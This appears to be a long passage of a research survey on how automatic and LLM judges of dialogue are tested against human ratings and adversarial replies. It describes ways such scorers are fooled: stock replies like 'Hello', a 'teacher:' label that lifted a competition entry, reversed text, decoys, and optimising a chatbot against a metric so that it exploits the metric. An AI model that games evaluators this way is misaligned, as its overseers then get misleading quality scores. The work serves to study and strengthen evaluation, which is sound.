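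$$score(c, r, \hat{r}) = \frac{c^T M \hat{r} + r^T N \hat{r} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

*M* and *N* are grids of numbers that training adjusts to fit the human ratings. The first term is high when the candidate suits the conversation, and the second is high when the candidate resembles the reference. The constants α and β bring the result into the range from 1 to 5.

On 616 replies held out of training, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings and a Spearman correlation of 0.428. The four-word version of BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.073 on the same replies. When Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies, the correlation rose to 0.954, though with only four sources this is weak evidence. They also rechecked BLEU's earlier correlation of 0.34 on a Twitter dataset in which processing had left a speaker marker at the start of every line.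 When they deleted the markers, the correlation fell to 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size.

ADEM's developers also trained it on replies from three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each source in turn. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings averaged only 0.13, and for one chatbot it was 0.03. Part of this drop is expected because replies from a single source vary less in quality than replies from four. But it suggests that much of ADEM's 0.436 correlation across all four sources came from telling good sources from bad ones.

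Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, then tried to get wrong scores from the network. They took Twitter conversations whose final replies had average human ratings of 4 or higher, altered those replies and used the network to score them again.

| Reply | Average ADEM score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 48.66% |
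| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47.02% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 50.64% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 86.93% |

ADEM also gave a higher average score, 3.03, to replies that repeated the conversation than to the original replies. Reversing replies changed their individual scores, and the correlation between the scores before and after was only 0.52. But the scores rose about as often as they fell, so ADEM did about as well as chance at choosing between a sentence and its reversal.

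Sai and colleagues trace the problem to the form of the scoring function. For a given conversation and reference, everything in it is fixed except the candidate's embedding, so the function reduces to a straight line:

$$score = a^T\hat{r} - b, \qquad a^T = \frac{c^T M + r^T N}{\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If ADEM gives two good replies scores of $s_1$ and $s_2$, it must give a score of $(1-t)s_1 + t s_2$ to any reply whose embedding lies a fraction *t* of the way from the first to the second. For example, if the good replies score 4.4 and 4.8, a reply halfway between them scores 4.6, even if it is nonsense. ADEM therefore cannot give high scores to two different good replies and a low score to a bad one that lies between them. This is a severe limit in dialogue, where good replies differ so much.

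The embeddings were also bunched together. Their conicity, the average cosine similarity between each embedding and the mean of them all, was 0.59 for 200,000 Twitter replies, where 1 would mean that every embedding pointed the same way. Similar embeddings get similar scores, and ADEM's scores for the original replies had a standard deviation of just 0.34. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM's scores were too rarely extreme. They attributed this to its training, which penalised the square of each error and so made scores near the average the safest. Both explanations may be right. Correlation could not have exposed the problem, because it ignores how widely a judge's scores are spread.

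Neither explanation accounts for word order in particular, but the training data probably do. Two of the three chatbots picked an existing tweet as their reply, so people had written about three quarters of the replies in the dataset. For that reason, Lowe and colleagues did not ask for fluency ratings. Because the training and test data contained hardly any garbled sentences, a network that did not use word order could correlate with human ratings almost as well as one that did.

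### Wrong replies that share words with the conversation

Reversed sentences are easy for a person to spot, and a better model might learn to spot them too. A harder test needs replies that are fluent but wrong. Developers had usually obtained wrong replies by taking a random line from another conversation, which tends to be off topic. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) asked people to write better decoys for a dataset called DailyDialog++. The writers took words from the conversation, or closely related words, and used them in a reply that made no sense there. In one conversation, a man boasts that he can do 30 push-ups a minute and his friend doubts it. One decoy is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

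DailyDialog++ has five good replies for each of about 19,000 conversations, and five decoys for each of 11,429 of them. The researchers used it to test several trained scorers, including a new one of their own called DEB. They built DEB from BERT, a small language model suited to classifying text, and trained it to accept replies that fit the conversation and reject the rest. They trained it first on Reddit conversations from a collection of 727 million pairs of context and reply, then on DailyDialog++ with random wrong replies.

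When half the test replies were good and half were random wrong ones, DEB was right 88.27% of the time. When decoys replaced the random replies, its accuracy fell to 66.75%, where guessing would give 50%. That figure overstates how well DEB detected decoys, because half the test consisted of the same good replies, and DEB accepted 87.9% of those. It rejected about 89% of the random wrong replies but only 45.6% of the decoys.

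DEB had passed the usual test. On 500 replies from five chatbots, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 and a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the average of five people's ratings. RUBER-Large, an older type of scorer, had a Pearson correlation of 0.27. Yet RUBER-Large did slightly better than DEB when the wrong replies were decoys, at 68.94%. (Across the five chatbots DEB's average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.973 with people's. The researchers themselves call such figures unreliable, because there are only five points.)

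Training on decoys removed most of the weakness. Adding decoys for just 100 conversations to the training data raised the share of decoys that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%. When DEB was trained on the full set of decoys and random replies, its accuracy on good replies and decoys reached 92.65%. DEB evidently could learn to reject decoys but had lacked examples of them.

It is less certain how much the model had learned about relevance. The decoys averaged 13.8 words and the good replies 10.1, so a model could identify some decoys by their length. RUBER-Large's results give some reason to suspect this kind of shortcut. After training with decoys as its only wrong replies, it was 90.49% accurate against decoys but only 63.99% accurate against random wrong replies, which should be easier to reject.

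Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, tested for a wider range of flaws. They wrote programs that damage a reply in a dozen ways, such as swapping names or repeating words. To create a contradiction, a program adds a "not", so that a witness who has just described a gunman denies having seen him. One scorer they tested, DialogRPT, is a set of models trained on Reddit to predict, among other things, upvotes and whether a reply belongs to its conversation. It failed to mark down 72% to 87% of the contradictions, depending on the dataset. Its lowest error rate, 13%, was for rejecting out-of-place replies on Reddit, a task close to what it was trained to do.

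The programs that altered the conversations sometimes made mistakes. Khalid and Lee checked 250 altered conversations and found that the alteration had worked as intended in 84%. Faulty alterations could therefore explain most of a 13% error rate, but not a 72% one. Their results also show how a useless judge can appear to pass. A scorer for customer satisfaction gave almost every conversation the same score, so it missed nearly all the contradictions. But its error rate was only 1% on a test where the alteration kept the meaning and the score was supposed to stay the same.

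### A label worth five places

In 2023 an oddity of this kind changed the result of a competition in which eight teams built systems to play the teacher in online English lessons. Tack, Kochmar and colleagues (2023), in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*, ranked the entries by two automatic scores, DialogRPT and BERTScore. BERTScore compares word embeddings in the reply with those in the real teacher's reply. A team from Cornell entered the same GPT-4 replies twice, once unchanged and once with "teacher:" in front of each.

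The label raised the entry's DialogRPT score from 0.36 to 0.47, moving it from sixth place to first on that score. Most of the gain came from the part that predicts upvotes, which rose from 0.40 to 0.52, while the part that measures relevance fell from 0.93 to 0.86. On the overall leaderboard, which also counted BERTScore, the label moved the entry from sixth place to third. The organisers could afford human ratings for only the top three entries, so without the label, another team's system would have been rated instead.

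The systems that came first and second on the competition's leaderboard also came first and second with the human raters. This agreement made the automatic scores look sound and gave no reason to suspect that a label could move an entry five places. Tack and colleagues also report that one team found that answering "Hello" to everything gave the best result on the upvote score and on one part of BERTScore.

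Agreement on the order of the top entries is a very coarse test, though. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, Vasselli and Watanabe made a finer comparison, between DialogRPT's scores and human ratings of individual replies, and found a correlation of about zero. The label is a good reason to test a scorer before relying on it, but it is little evidence about judges that do correlate well with people.

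### Correlation is necessary but not sufficient

Vasselli and Watanabe provide more useful evidence about such judges. They compared DialogRPT with two LLM judges and with UniEval, a smaller model trained to answer yes/no questions about a reply. For each scorer, they measured the Spearman correlation with human ratings and the attack success rate for each kind of bad reply, counting ties as successful attacks.

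| Scorer | Correlation with people | Fooled by a "user:" label | Fooled by a repeat of the previous remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 75% | 60% |
| UniEval | 0.49 | 7% | 67% |
| DialogRPT | -0.02 | 100% | 19% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have similar correlations with human ratings, but GPT-4 almost always marks down a reply that repeats what the other person has just said, while GPT-3.5 usually doesn't. DialogRPT's scores have no correlation with human ratings, yet it handles repeats better than GPT-3.5. The results for replies with a stray label are harder to interpret, because the two GPT models gave whole-number scores, which often tie, and a good reply may deserve the same score with or without the label. Vasselli and Watanabe, working with Nohejl, later found two GPT-4o scoring methods that also had similar correlations but differed in robustness.

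Known-answer tests cannot replace correlation either. A program that gave a 1 to any reply with its words reversed and a random score from 2 to 5 to everything else would pass the reversal test every time but be useless for comparing chatbots. A judge of general quality has to follow people's ratings of ordinary replies and also catch the failures that those replies rarely include. Khalid and Lee similarly conclude from their results that a single measure such as correlation does not capture how unevenly a scorer performs.

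Correlation with human ratings is necessary only when people agree on those ratings and the judge's task is to rate overall quality. A developer who uses a judge only to flag false statements needs to know its sensitivity and precision in detecting them, not its correlation with ratings of engagingness.

### Do artificial failures matter?

One objection to Khalid and Lee's tests is that no modern chatbot reverses its sentences or answers a boast about push-ups with a remark about windows. They concede that many of their test cases are simplistic. If a judge only ever rates fluent replies, its inability to recognise scrambled ones may not matter.

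A judge's blind spot does no harm if the systems it scores never produce the flaw and nothing pushes them towards it. Some test cases are also barely flawed. Vasselli and Watanabe counted it as a failure when a judge scored a reply without punctuation at least as high as the original, and GPT-4 failed in 32% of cases. But when people rated 150 replies without punctuation in a test of ADEM, the average was 4.83 out of 5, so a judge that ignores missing punctuation is agreeing with people. Testers should check that people think a perturbation makes the reply worse before treating it as damage.

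Failure on an artificial test does predict real failures when it shows that a judge ignores something ordinary verdicts depend on. "Anna paid for Tom" and "Tom paid for Anna" contain the same words, and both are fluent. If the conversation has established who paid, one of them is false, and a judge that ignores word order cannot tell which. Similarly, a judge that responds to shared vocabulary instead of relevance will overrate any chatbot that picks up a keyword but misses the point, which is a more natural mistake than the decoys in DailyDialog++.

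*Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (Hicke, Masand and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with natural wording. In an English lesson, the teacher asks the student what must be done with a charger that is plugged in but should not be. The teacher's answer is "plugged out". BERTScore gives 0.90 to the correct answer "disconnected" and 0.91 to the opposite, "plugged in".

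Failures seen in artificial tests also occur in practice when somebody uses the judge to choose among many replies or to train a chatbot, because both uses favour replies that the judge overrates. In one test of ADEM, researchers scored 470,000 real tweets as replies to each conversation and kept the one with the highest score. ADEM gave the selected tweets an average of 3.93, compared with 2.75 for the original replies. People rated 250 of the selected tweets and gave them an average of 1.9.

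In one of these conversations, somebody says they are getting over a cold. The original, sympathetic reply got a 5 from people and 2.9 from ADEM. A tweet from the database offering an autographed copy of something got a 1 from people and 3.9 from ADEM. These were ordinary, unaltered tweets, and the search found the cases where ADEM's scores were most wrong.

The winning team in the 2023 competition selected some of its replies this way, generating several candidates and using DialogRPT to pick one. The team noticed that DialogRPT often scored complete answers higher than replies that helped the student work out the answer, which is a drawback when choosing a teacher's replies.

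One training experiment gives less clear evidence. Hicke and colleagues trained a small model, Flan-T5, with an equal mix of BERTScore and DialogRPT as its reward. On the validation data it reached 0.89 on BERTScore and 0.71 on DialogRPT, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to exploit them. On new test data the scores fell to 0.66 and 0.34. A trick that works in any conversation, such as answering "Hello", should have kept at least one score high there too. The fall fits better with overfitting to the training conversations, which is how the researchers themselves explain the poor test results.

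## Can judges tell a false reply from a true one?

In 2023, ChatGPT mostly could not tell a false reply from a true one. Newer judges have more factual knowledge, but they still do poorly when the fact they need is in neither their training data nor the prompt. The most direct test on dialogue is *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, in which Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT and three smaller models rate replies that were fluent but false.

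Two of these replies gave Munich and Stuttgart as Wim Wenders's hometown. ChatGPT scored them 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1 for consistency. The study's scale defined ten levels. A reply that fits the conversation but departs from established facts belongs on the fifth level, between 0.4 and 0.5. A score of 0.85 falls on the ninth, which is for replies that are both logically consistent and factual.

### Why open-ended conversations flatter a judge

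Researchers had mostly tested LLM judges of dialogue on two sets of 60 conversations, Topical-Chat and Persona-Chat. Liu and colleagues labelled the contexts in both and found that every one was open-ended. In such contexts, a judge that scores everything high will usually be about right.

Suppose people rate four replies to "What do you think of Tokyo?" at 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and the judge gives each of them 0.9. Its average error is 0.05. If the same judge also gives 0.9 to each of four replies about Wenders's hometown, but people rate the true reply 0.9 and the three false ones 0.3 each, its average error on those replies is 0.45.

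This argument applies to measures of agreement but not to correlation, because a judge that gives every reply the same score has no correlation with anything. ChatGPT's average Pearson correlations of 0.55 on Topical-Chat and 0.45 on Persona-Chat therefore reflect some ability to rank replies. But neither set had contexts with only one correct answer, so the correlations don't show whether ChatGPT would notice a wrong answer.

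Judges still look more reliable than they are when the test data are one-sided. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three people checked an LLM judge's verdicts on the factual claims in 100 responses and endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. An annotator who ticked "agree" every time without reading would have endorsed 100%. The researchers consider the human review only a limited check because nearly all the labels were the same.

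### Two sets of false replies

Liu and colleagues built two adversarial test sets. One, KdConv-ADV, has 91 closed-ended and 91 open-ended contexts from a Chinese collection of conversations that draw on factual knowledge. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each context. Annotators then changed key information in the closed-ended replies to make them false, and corrected the open-ended replies against the collection's knowledge base. For every context, the researchers kept the three replies with the lowest BLEU scores, so that both good and bad replies shared few words with the reference.

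Liu and colleagues withheld the facts from the judges because developers can rarely supply an accurate set for every conversation.

In one of these conversations, a speaker asks where in Japan the film director Hayao Miyazaki is from. The reference reply gives Tokyo. The false replies give Taipei, Yamaguchi Prefecture "in Chang'an Kyushu", and Matsuyama City in "Ehime Prefecture, Tokyo". ChatGPT gave all three 1.0 for consistency and the reference 0.9. A judge could have rejected these replies without knowing anything about Miyazaki. Taipei is not in Japan, and Ehime is a separate prefecture on a different island from Tokyo.

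DSTC7-ADV consists of English conversations about videos. For each of 342 closed-ended contexts, the source data contain six human replies that mean the same thing. The researchers made an equal number of false examples through small edits, such as adding "not" or changing "only one person" to "only two persons". This time the judges had the facts, because a description of the video came before the conversation.

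Three graduate students rated the replies for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. They agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.766. The table shows Pearson correlations with their mean ratings, averaged over the four qualities.

| | KdConv-ADV, all | Open-ended | Closed-ended | DSTC7-ADV, all | Unaltered | Made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
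| ChatGPT | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.082 | 0.392 | 0.230 | -0.001 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.380 | 0.091 | -0.009 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.433 | 0.081 | 0.898 | 0.103 | -0.016 | 0.002 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.430 | 0.080 | 0.876 | 0.115 | -0.019 | 0.002 |

BLEU-4, the usual version of BLEU, counts matching runs of up to four words, and BLEU-3 counts runs of up to three. Both beat ChatGPT on the full KdConv-ADV set but did much worse on DSTC7-ADV.

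### What the correlations measure

BLEU's 0.898 on closed-ended contexts is surprisingly high given how badly it did in earlier tests of dialogue, and it results from how the researchers built the set. KdConv-ADV has four candidates per context, but the annotators produced only three, so the fourth is evidently the reference. It gets a perfect score because BLEU compares it with itself. The other three are false replies that the researchers chose for their low BLEU scores.

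Within one conversation, BLEU might give the four candidates 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while people give them 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, for a Pearson correlation of 1.00. If the set also included a true reply in different words, which BLEU would score 0.1 and people 0.9, the correlation would fall to 0.61. If the reference were then removed from the candidates, all the remaining ones would have the same BLEU score, and BLEU could not separate the true reply from the false ones.

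BLEU's win over ChatGPT on this set therefore means very little, but ChatGPT still did poorly. In each closed-ended context it rated one true reply and three false ones, yet its scores had an average correlation of only 0.082 with people's. For consistency, the quality that depends most directly on the facts, the correlation was 0.034.

ChatGPT's near-zero figure on DSTC7-ADV (-0.001) has a different meaning because it must cover only false replies. People probably gave nearly all of these low ratings, which leaves few differences for a judge to match. The published tables label this column "closed-ended" and the one beside it "open-ended", but DSTC7-ADV has no open-ended contexts. If the labels were correct, the "closed-ended" figures would match those for the whole set. They don't, so the "closed-ended" column must hold the false replies and the "open-ended" column the unaltered ones.

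The pooled correlation, which is calculated over the whole set, can be high even when the correlation within each group is zero. In this invented example, four replies are true and four are false.

| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| True replies | 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 |
| False replies | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 |

The correlation is 0 within each group but 0.70 over all eight replies, because the judge scores false replies a tenth of a point lower on average than true ones. It still gives every false reply at least 0.8.

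In the published DSTC7-ADV example, ChatGPT gave a consistency score of 1.0 to every reply that correctly said there was one person in the video, and 0.9 to every altered reply. By attack success rate, the judge makes no errors here, because each original scores higher than its altered version. But a developer who used the judge to block replies that scored below 0.8 would let every false reply through.

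Even that small gap may be partly due to grammar rather than fact-checking. Some of the edits damaged the grammar ("there is not only one person man"), and "not only a single man" sounds like the start of a longer sentence. ChatGPT also lowered the altered replies' fluency scores in the same example, from 1.0 to 0.9. A judge that marks down clumsy English would get some credit on this test for spotting falsehoods.

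High scores in a narrow range were a general problem. Most of ChatGPT's scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0 on KdConv-ADV and between 0.5 and 1.0 on DSTC7-ADV. When Liu and colleagues asked models for a level from 1 to 10, the models could give every reply the same level, such as 10. This made it impossible to calculate a correlation, so the researchers switched to decimals. They also ran ChatGPT with random sampling, so some differences of a tenth of a point are probably due to chance.

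ChatGPT's correlation is higher on DSTC7-ADV, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the supplied facts, but the two datasets also differ in language, subject and how their false replies came about. To measure what the facts contribute, researchers have to judge the same replies with and without them.

### When the judge does not know the answer

Nobody appears to have rerun either set with judges from 2025 or 2026. The evidence on newer judges comes from similar tests, most of which use questions and answers instead of chat.

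*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can grade an answer to a question that it would get wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 80 conversations, each with a question and a follow-up, along with the correct answers to both. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all the questions, and experts marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges.

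The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts when the judge graded one answer at a time, with and without an expert's reference answer in the prompt.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | With reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
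| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did worse on the questions it had itself got wrong, and most were close to chance. With a reference answer, all five scored at least 0.56 on those questions, and GPT-4o rose from 0.16 to 0.81. The 0.81 does not show that GPT-4o judges best on questions it can't answer, because the questions it got right are a different set.

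Letting a judge write its own reference answer does not help on questions the judge gets wrong. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers to such questions, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own.

These models are now old, and a stronger one would get fewer of the questions wrong. But the finding applies to any question a judge cannot answer, and conversations contain many of these. For example, a judge cannot work out from general knowledge whether a customer's parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday.

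### What supplying the facts changes

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same judge on the same text with and without the source material, a comparison that KdConv-ADV and DSTC7-ADV do not allow. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Material | Without the facts | With the facts | With a reference answer instead |
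|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue (HaluEval) | 0.614 | 0.639 | |
| Answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.645 | 0.852 | 0.919 |
| Claims about a document (LLM-AggreFact) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 | |
| News summaries (FRANK) | 0.565 | 0.769 | 0.552 |

The range for claims about a document covers Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even a more capable judge must see the document to check a claim against it. Without the document, all three judges were within 0.022 of each other, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

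In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replies that its sources don't give a figure. In three runs, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the sources, it found that one of them gives a price range per square foot.

The row on dialogue is the closest to DSTC7-ADV, and it shows hardly any gain. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use the facts at that length. They give the same explanation for long documents, which it suits better than chat. Another possibility is that replies in a conversation mix facts with opinions and small talk, which the supplied knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. The large gains on questions and documents may therefore not carry over to dialogue.

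The last column shows that for closed-ended questions, which have one correct answer, the reference helped the judge even more than the underlying facts did. Part of that advantage comes from correct answers simply repeating the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers (88% against 85%). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) likewise gives its judge the correct answer to each search question.

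News articles, by contrast, allow many good summaries. Adding a reference summary to the article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. With the reference alone, the judge did no better than with neither. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. The result comes from one dataset and one judge, though three runs gave nearly the same figures. If it holds for dialogue, a developer should give the judge a reference for a question about Wenders's hometown but not for one asking for an opinion of Tokyo.

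Without the article, the judge erred in the opposite direction from ChatGPT. It caught 93% of the false sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. The task probably explains much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to list defects, told it what kinds to look for and combined the lists from three runs, while Liu and colleagues asked for a score. When a judge lacks the facts, the prompt can bias it towards approving or faulting a reply.

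Leniency remains a problem, however. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. The models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but were poor at catching incorrect feedback.

Some judges miss a falsehood even when they can see the source. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies AI systems that turn hearsay into fact when they save notes for later use. A judge saw both the original text and the note, and had to decide whether the note would mislead a later reader. On notes from a real system, it missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had flagged. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap with the human labeller but did not close it. The judge often explained, correctly, that the note kept the core fact, but overlooked that the note had dropped the doubt about it. Twenty notes and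 one rubric are limited evidence, but a chatbot makes the same kind of error in dialogue when it turns "my sister thinks it closes at six" into "it closes at six".

### When the judge disagrees with the answer it was given

A reference also helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the answer provided. For each question, the judges graded one response that matched the true answer and another that matched the false one. A judge that marked every response "incorrect" would be right half the time.

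When given the real reference answer, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses correctly on a set of science questions. With a false reference chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 49.8%. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 96.0% to 36.2%, which is worse than guessing, because it often graded by its own answer instead of the reference. The most common error was rejecting a response that matched the reference exactly. Accuracy barely changed when the replacement reference was an answer the judge itself had given, so the errors came from a conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer, not from an inability to compare two answers.

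GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason before it answers fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version without this training fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix the problem, so the gain seems to come more from how the newer models were trained than from the prompt.

When a reference is wrong through carelessness, a judge that overrules it gives the better verdict. But a judge's training data won't include a company's new refund policy from last week or a record set yesterday. If the judge relies on that data instead of the reference, it will mark an up-to-date reply as false.

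Reference answers sometimes contain errors. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied for its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. They also tested how such errors affect judges, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference edited to be wrong. It was 0.50 with an unrelated reference, so a plausible mistake was far more harmful than irrelevant text.

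### Letting the judge search

Liu and colleagues withheld the facts because, for most open conversation, nobody has prepared them in advance. A judge with web search can look for them itself. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tried this with four small models (4 to 14 billion parameters) that judged answers to trivia and other factual questions.

The judge first gives a verdict from memory. If the probabilities of its possible verdicts are too evenly spread, it searches the web, reads the top three results and judges again. If it is still unsure, it abstains. The researchers set the two cut-offs on questions with known answers, so that the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives should stay under a chosen limit. They allow for chance variation in the sample. For example, if 12 of the 100 verdicts the judge gives are wrong, the true error rate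 could plausibly be as high as 19%, so these cut-offs would meet a limit of 20% but not 15%.

With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-8B could judge from memory only 7% of its own answers to one set of questions. With search, it could judge 82%. When it judged answers from the larger Llama 3.1 70B to the same questions, search raised the share from 22% to 47%. Search helped a lot, but less when the system under test was stronger than the judge.

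Searching can also make matters worse. In 14% to 29% of cases, the judge was less certain after reading the search results than before. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge passages that belonged to a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. Letting the judge abstain protects against some of this.

A limit of 20% allows one wrong verdict in five. When Badshah and colleagues lowered it to 5%, no judge could give a verdict on more than 21% of the answers in any set, even with search. Those error rates are approximate, because another small LLM decided which answers were correct by comparing them with the reference.

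## Do judges notice damaged, empty or repeated replies?

Strong judges notice most crude damage, such as reversed word order or a stock phrase in place of an answer. In a 2025 test, GPT-4o scored the original reply above its damaged version about 90% of the time, and about 97% when researchers used weighted scores. Even newer judges miss subtler damage. In a September 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Luna did not lower its score for more than a third of the items that another model had deliberately made worse. Most of these flaws can be spotted from the conversation alone, without the outside knowledge needed to catch a false hometown.

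Older scorers did poorly on such tests. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that simple tricks that people easily spot could fool even scorers whose scores correlated well with human ratings, much as changes to word order fooled ADEM and a stray label fooled DialogRPT. This left open whether LLM judges would do better if they could follow a conversation.

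### Thirty models on twelve datasets

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) tested 30 LLMs as judges of dialogue. Six of their datasets contain single replies and six contain whole conversations. The judges scored five qualities of replies, such as relevance and specificity, and five qualities of conversations, such as coherence and diversity.

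ChatGPT and Google's PaLM-2 gave ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged five runs. The other 28 models were open models and followed instructions less reliably. For these, the researchers asked a yes/no question, such as whether the reply was relevant to the context, and used the relative probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows Pearson correlations for some of the models, averaged over the five qualities.

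| Judge | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.554 | 0.644 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.541 | 0.605 |
| Tulu-13B | 0.444 | 0.564 |
| Chimera-13B | 0.428 | 0.567 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 0.364 | 0.522 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.326 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | 0.161 |

Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B with extra training on following instructions, so that training accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows. The choice of training examples mattered too. Tulu-13B and Vicuna-13B are the same size and both started from LLaMA, but Vicuna reached only 0.296 on single replies. Zhang and colleagues think Tulu did better because its instructions came from more varied sources.

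Pooling several weak judges helped in some cases. Averaging the scores of the three best open models for each quality matched ChatGPT on whole conversations (0.643) but not on single replies (0.496).

### GPT-4 in place of human raters

Many of these correlations are with ratings from GPT-4, not people. In most of the single-reply datasets, people had rated only some of the five qualities, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 supply the missing ratings. For whole conversations, they kept the human ratings for only one dataset, which has 125 conversations. They had GPT-4 rate the other five datasets afresh, for reasons such as poor agreement between raters or ratings from a single person. In total, GPT-4 produced 38 of the 60 sets of ratings, which cover five qualities in each of 12 datasets.

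GPT-4 rated each item five times, imitating five crowd workers. The correlations between its rounds of ratings were generally above 0.65, but that shows only that GPT-4 is fairly consistent with itself.

The substitution probably made the judges look better on single replies. People had rated specificity in only one of the six datasets. ChatGPT's correlation for specificity was 0.578 over all six, but 0.408 on the one with human ratings. PaLM-2's fell from 0.563 to 0.317 and Tulu's from 0.427 to 0.193. The figures for overall quality, which people had rated in every dataset, did not change. Some of the drop may be because that one dataset is harder. But several of the open models were trained on output from ChatGPT or GPT-4, and ChatGPT has the same developer as GPT-4, so the judges may well rate replies much as GPT-4 does.

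Zhang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's ratings could stand in for people's on the two datasets for which they used only human ratings. They ranked the judges by agreement with GPT-4 and again by agreement with people. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.85 for every quality except specificity, where it was 0.551. This supports their conclusions about which judges are better, but not the size of the judges' correlations with GPT-4, since every judge could agree more with GPT-4 than with people without changing the ranking.

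The result for GPT-4 as a judge is not circular in this way, because the researchers calculated it from human ratings only. GPT-4 averaged 0.564 on single replies and 0.669 on conversations, while ChatGPT averaged 0.479 and 0.627 on the same data.

### What the judges missed

The tests with damaged replies also avoid the problem, because the damage determines which version should score higher. Zhang and colleagues took the damaged single replies from Khalid and Lee, whose programs had altered replies from human conversations. One program swaps words for unlikely synonyms, so an offer to buy somebody lunch becomes "allow me purchase you luncheon today to give you back". Another makes replies empty, so a speaker asked whether they hate fighting the weekend crowds at the grocery store now says "I don't have a good answer to that."

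For each kind of damage, the researchers chose one quality that should suffer and compared the judge's score for the original, *q*, with its score for the damaged version, *p*. They counted the damage as detected only if the score fell by more than a threshold θ. The robustness ratio is the share of the *N* cases in which that happened:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_i - p_i > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

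The threshold was 0.3 for random replies and 0.2 for the other damage in this table.

| Damage to a reply | Quality scored | PaLM-2 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | Relevance | 0.623 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| Pronouns swapped | Relevance | 0.388 | 0.189 | 0.272 |
| Names swapped | Relevance | 0.391 | 0.160 | 0.337 |
| Contradiction | Relevance | 0.529 | 0.102 | 0.529 |
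| Words repeated | Understandability | 0.127 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| Unlikely synonyms | Understandability | 0.307 | 0.451 | 0.065 |
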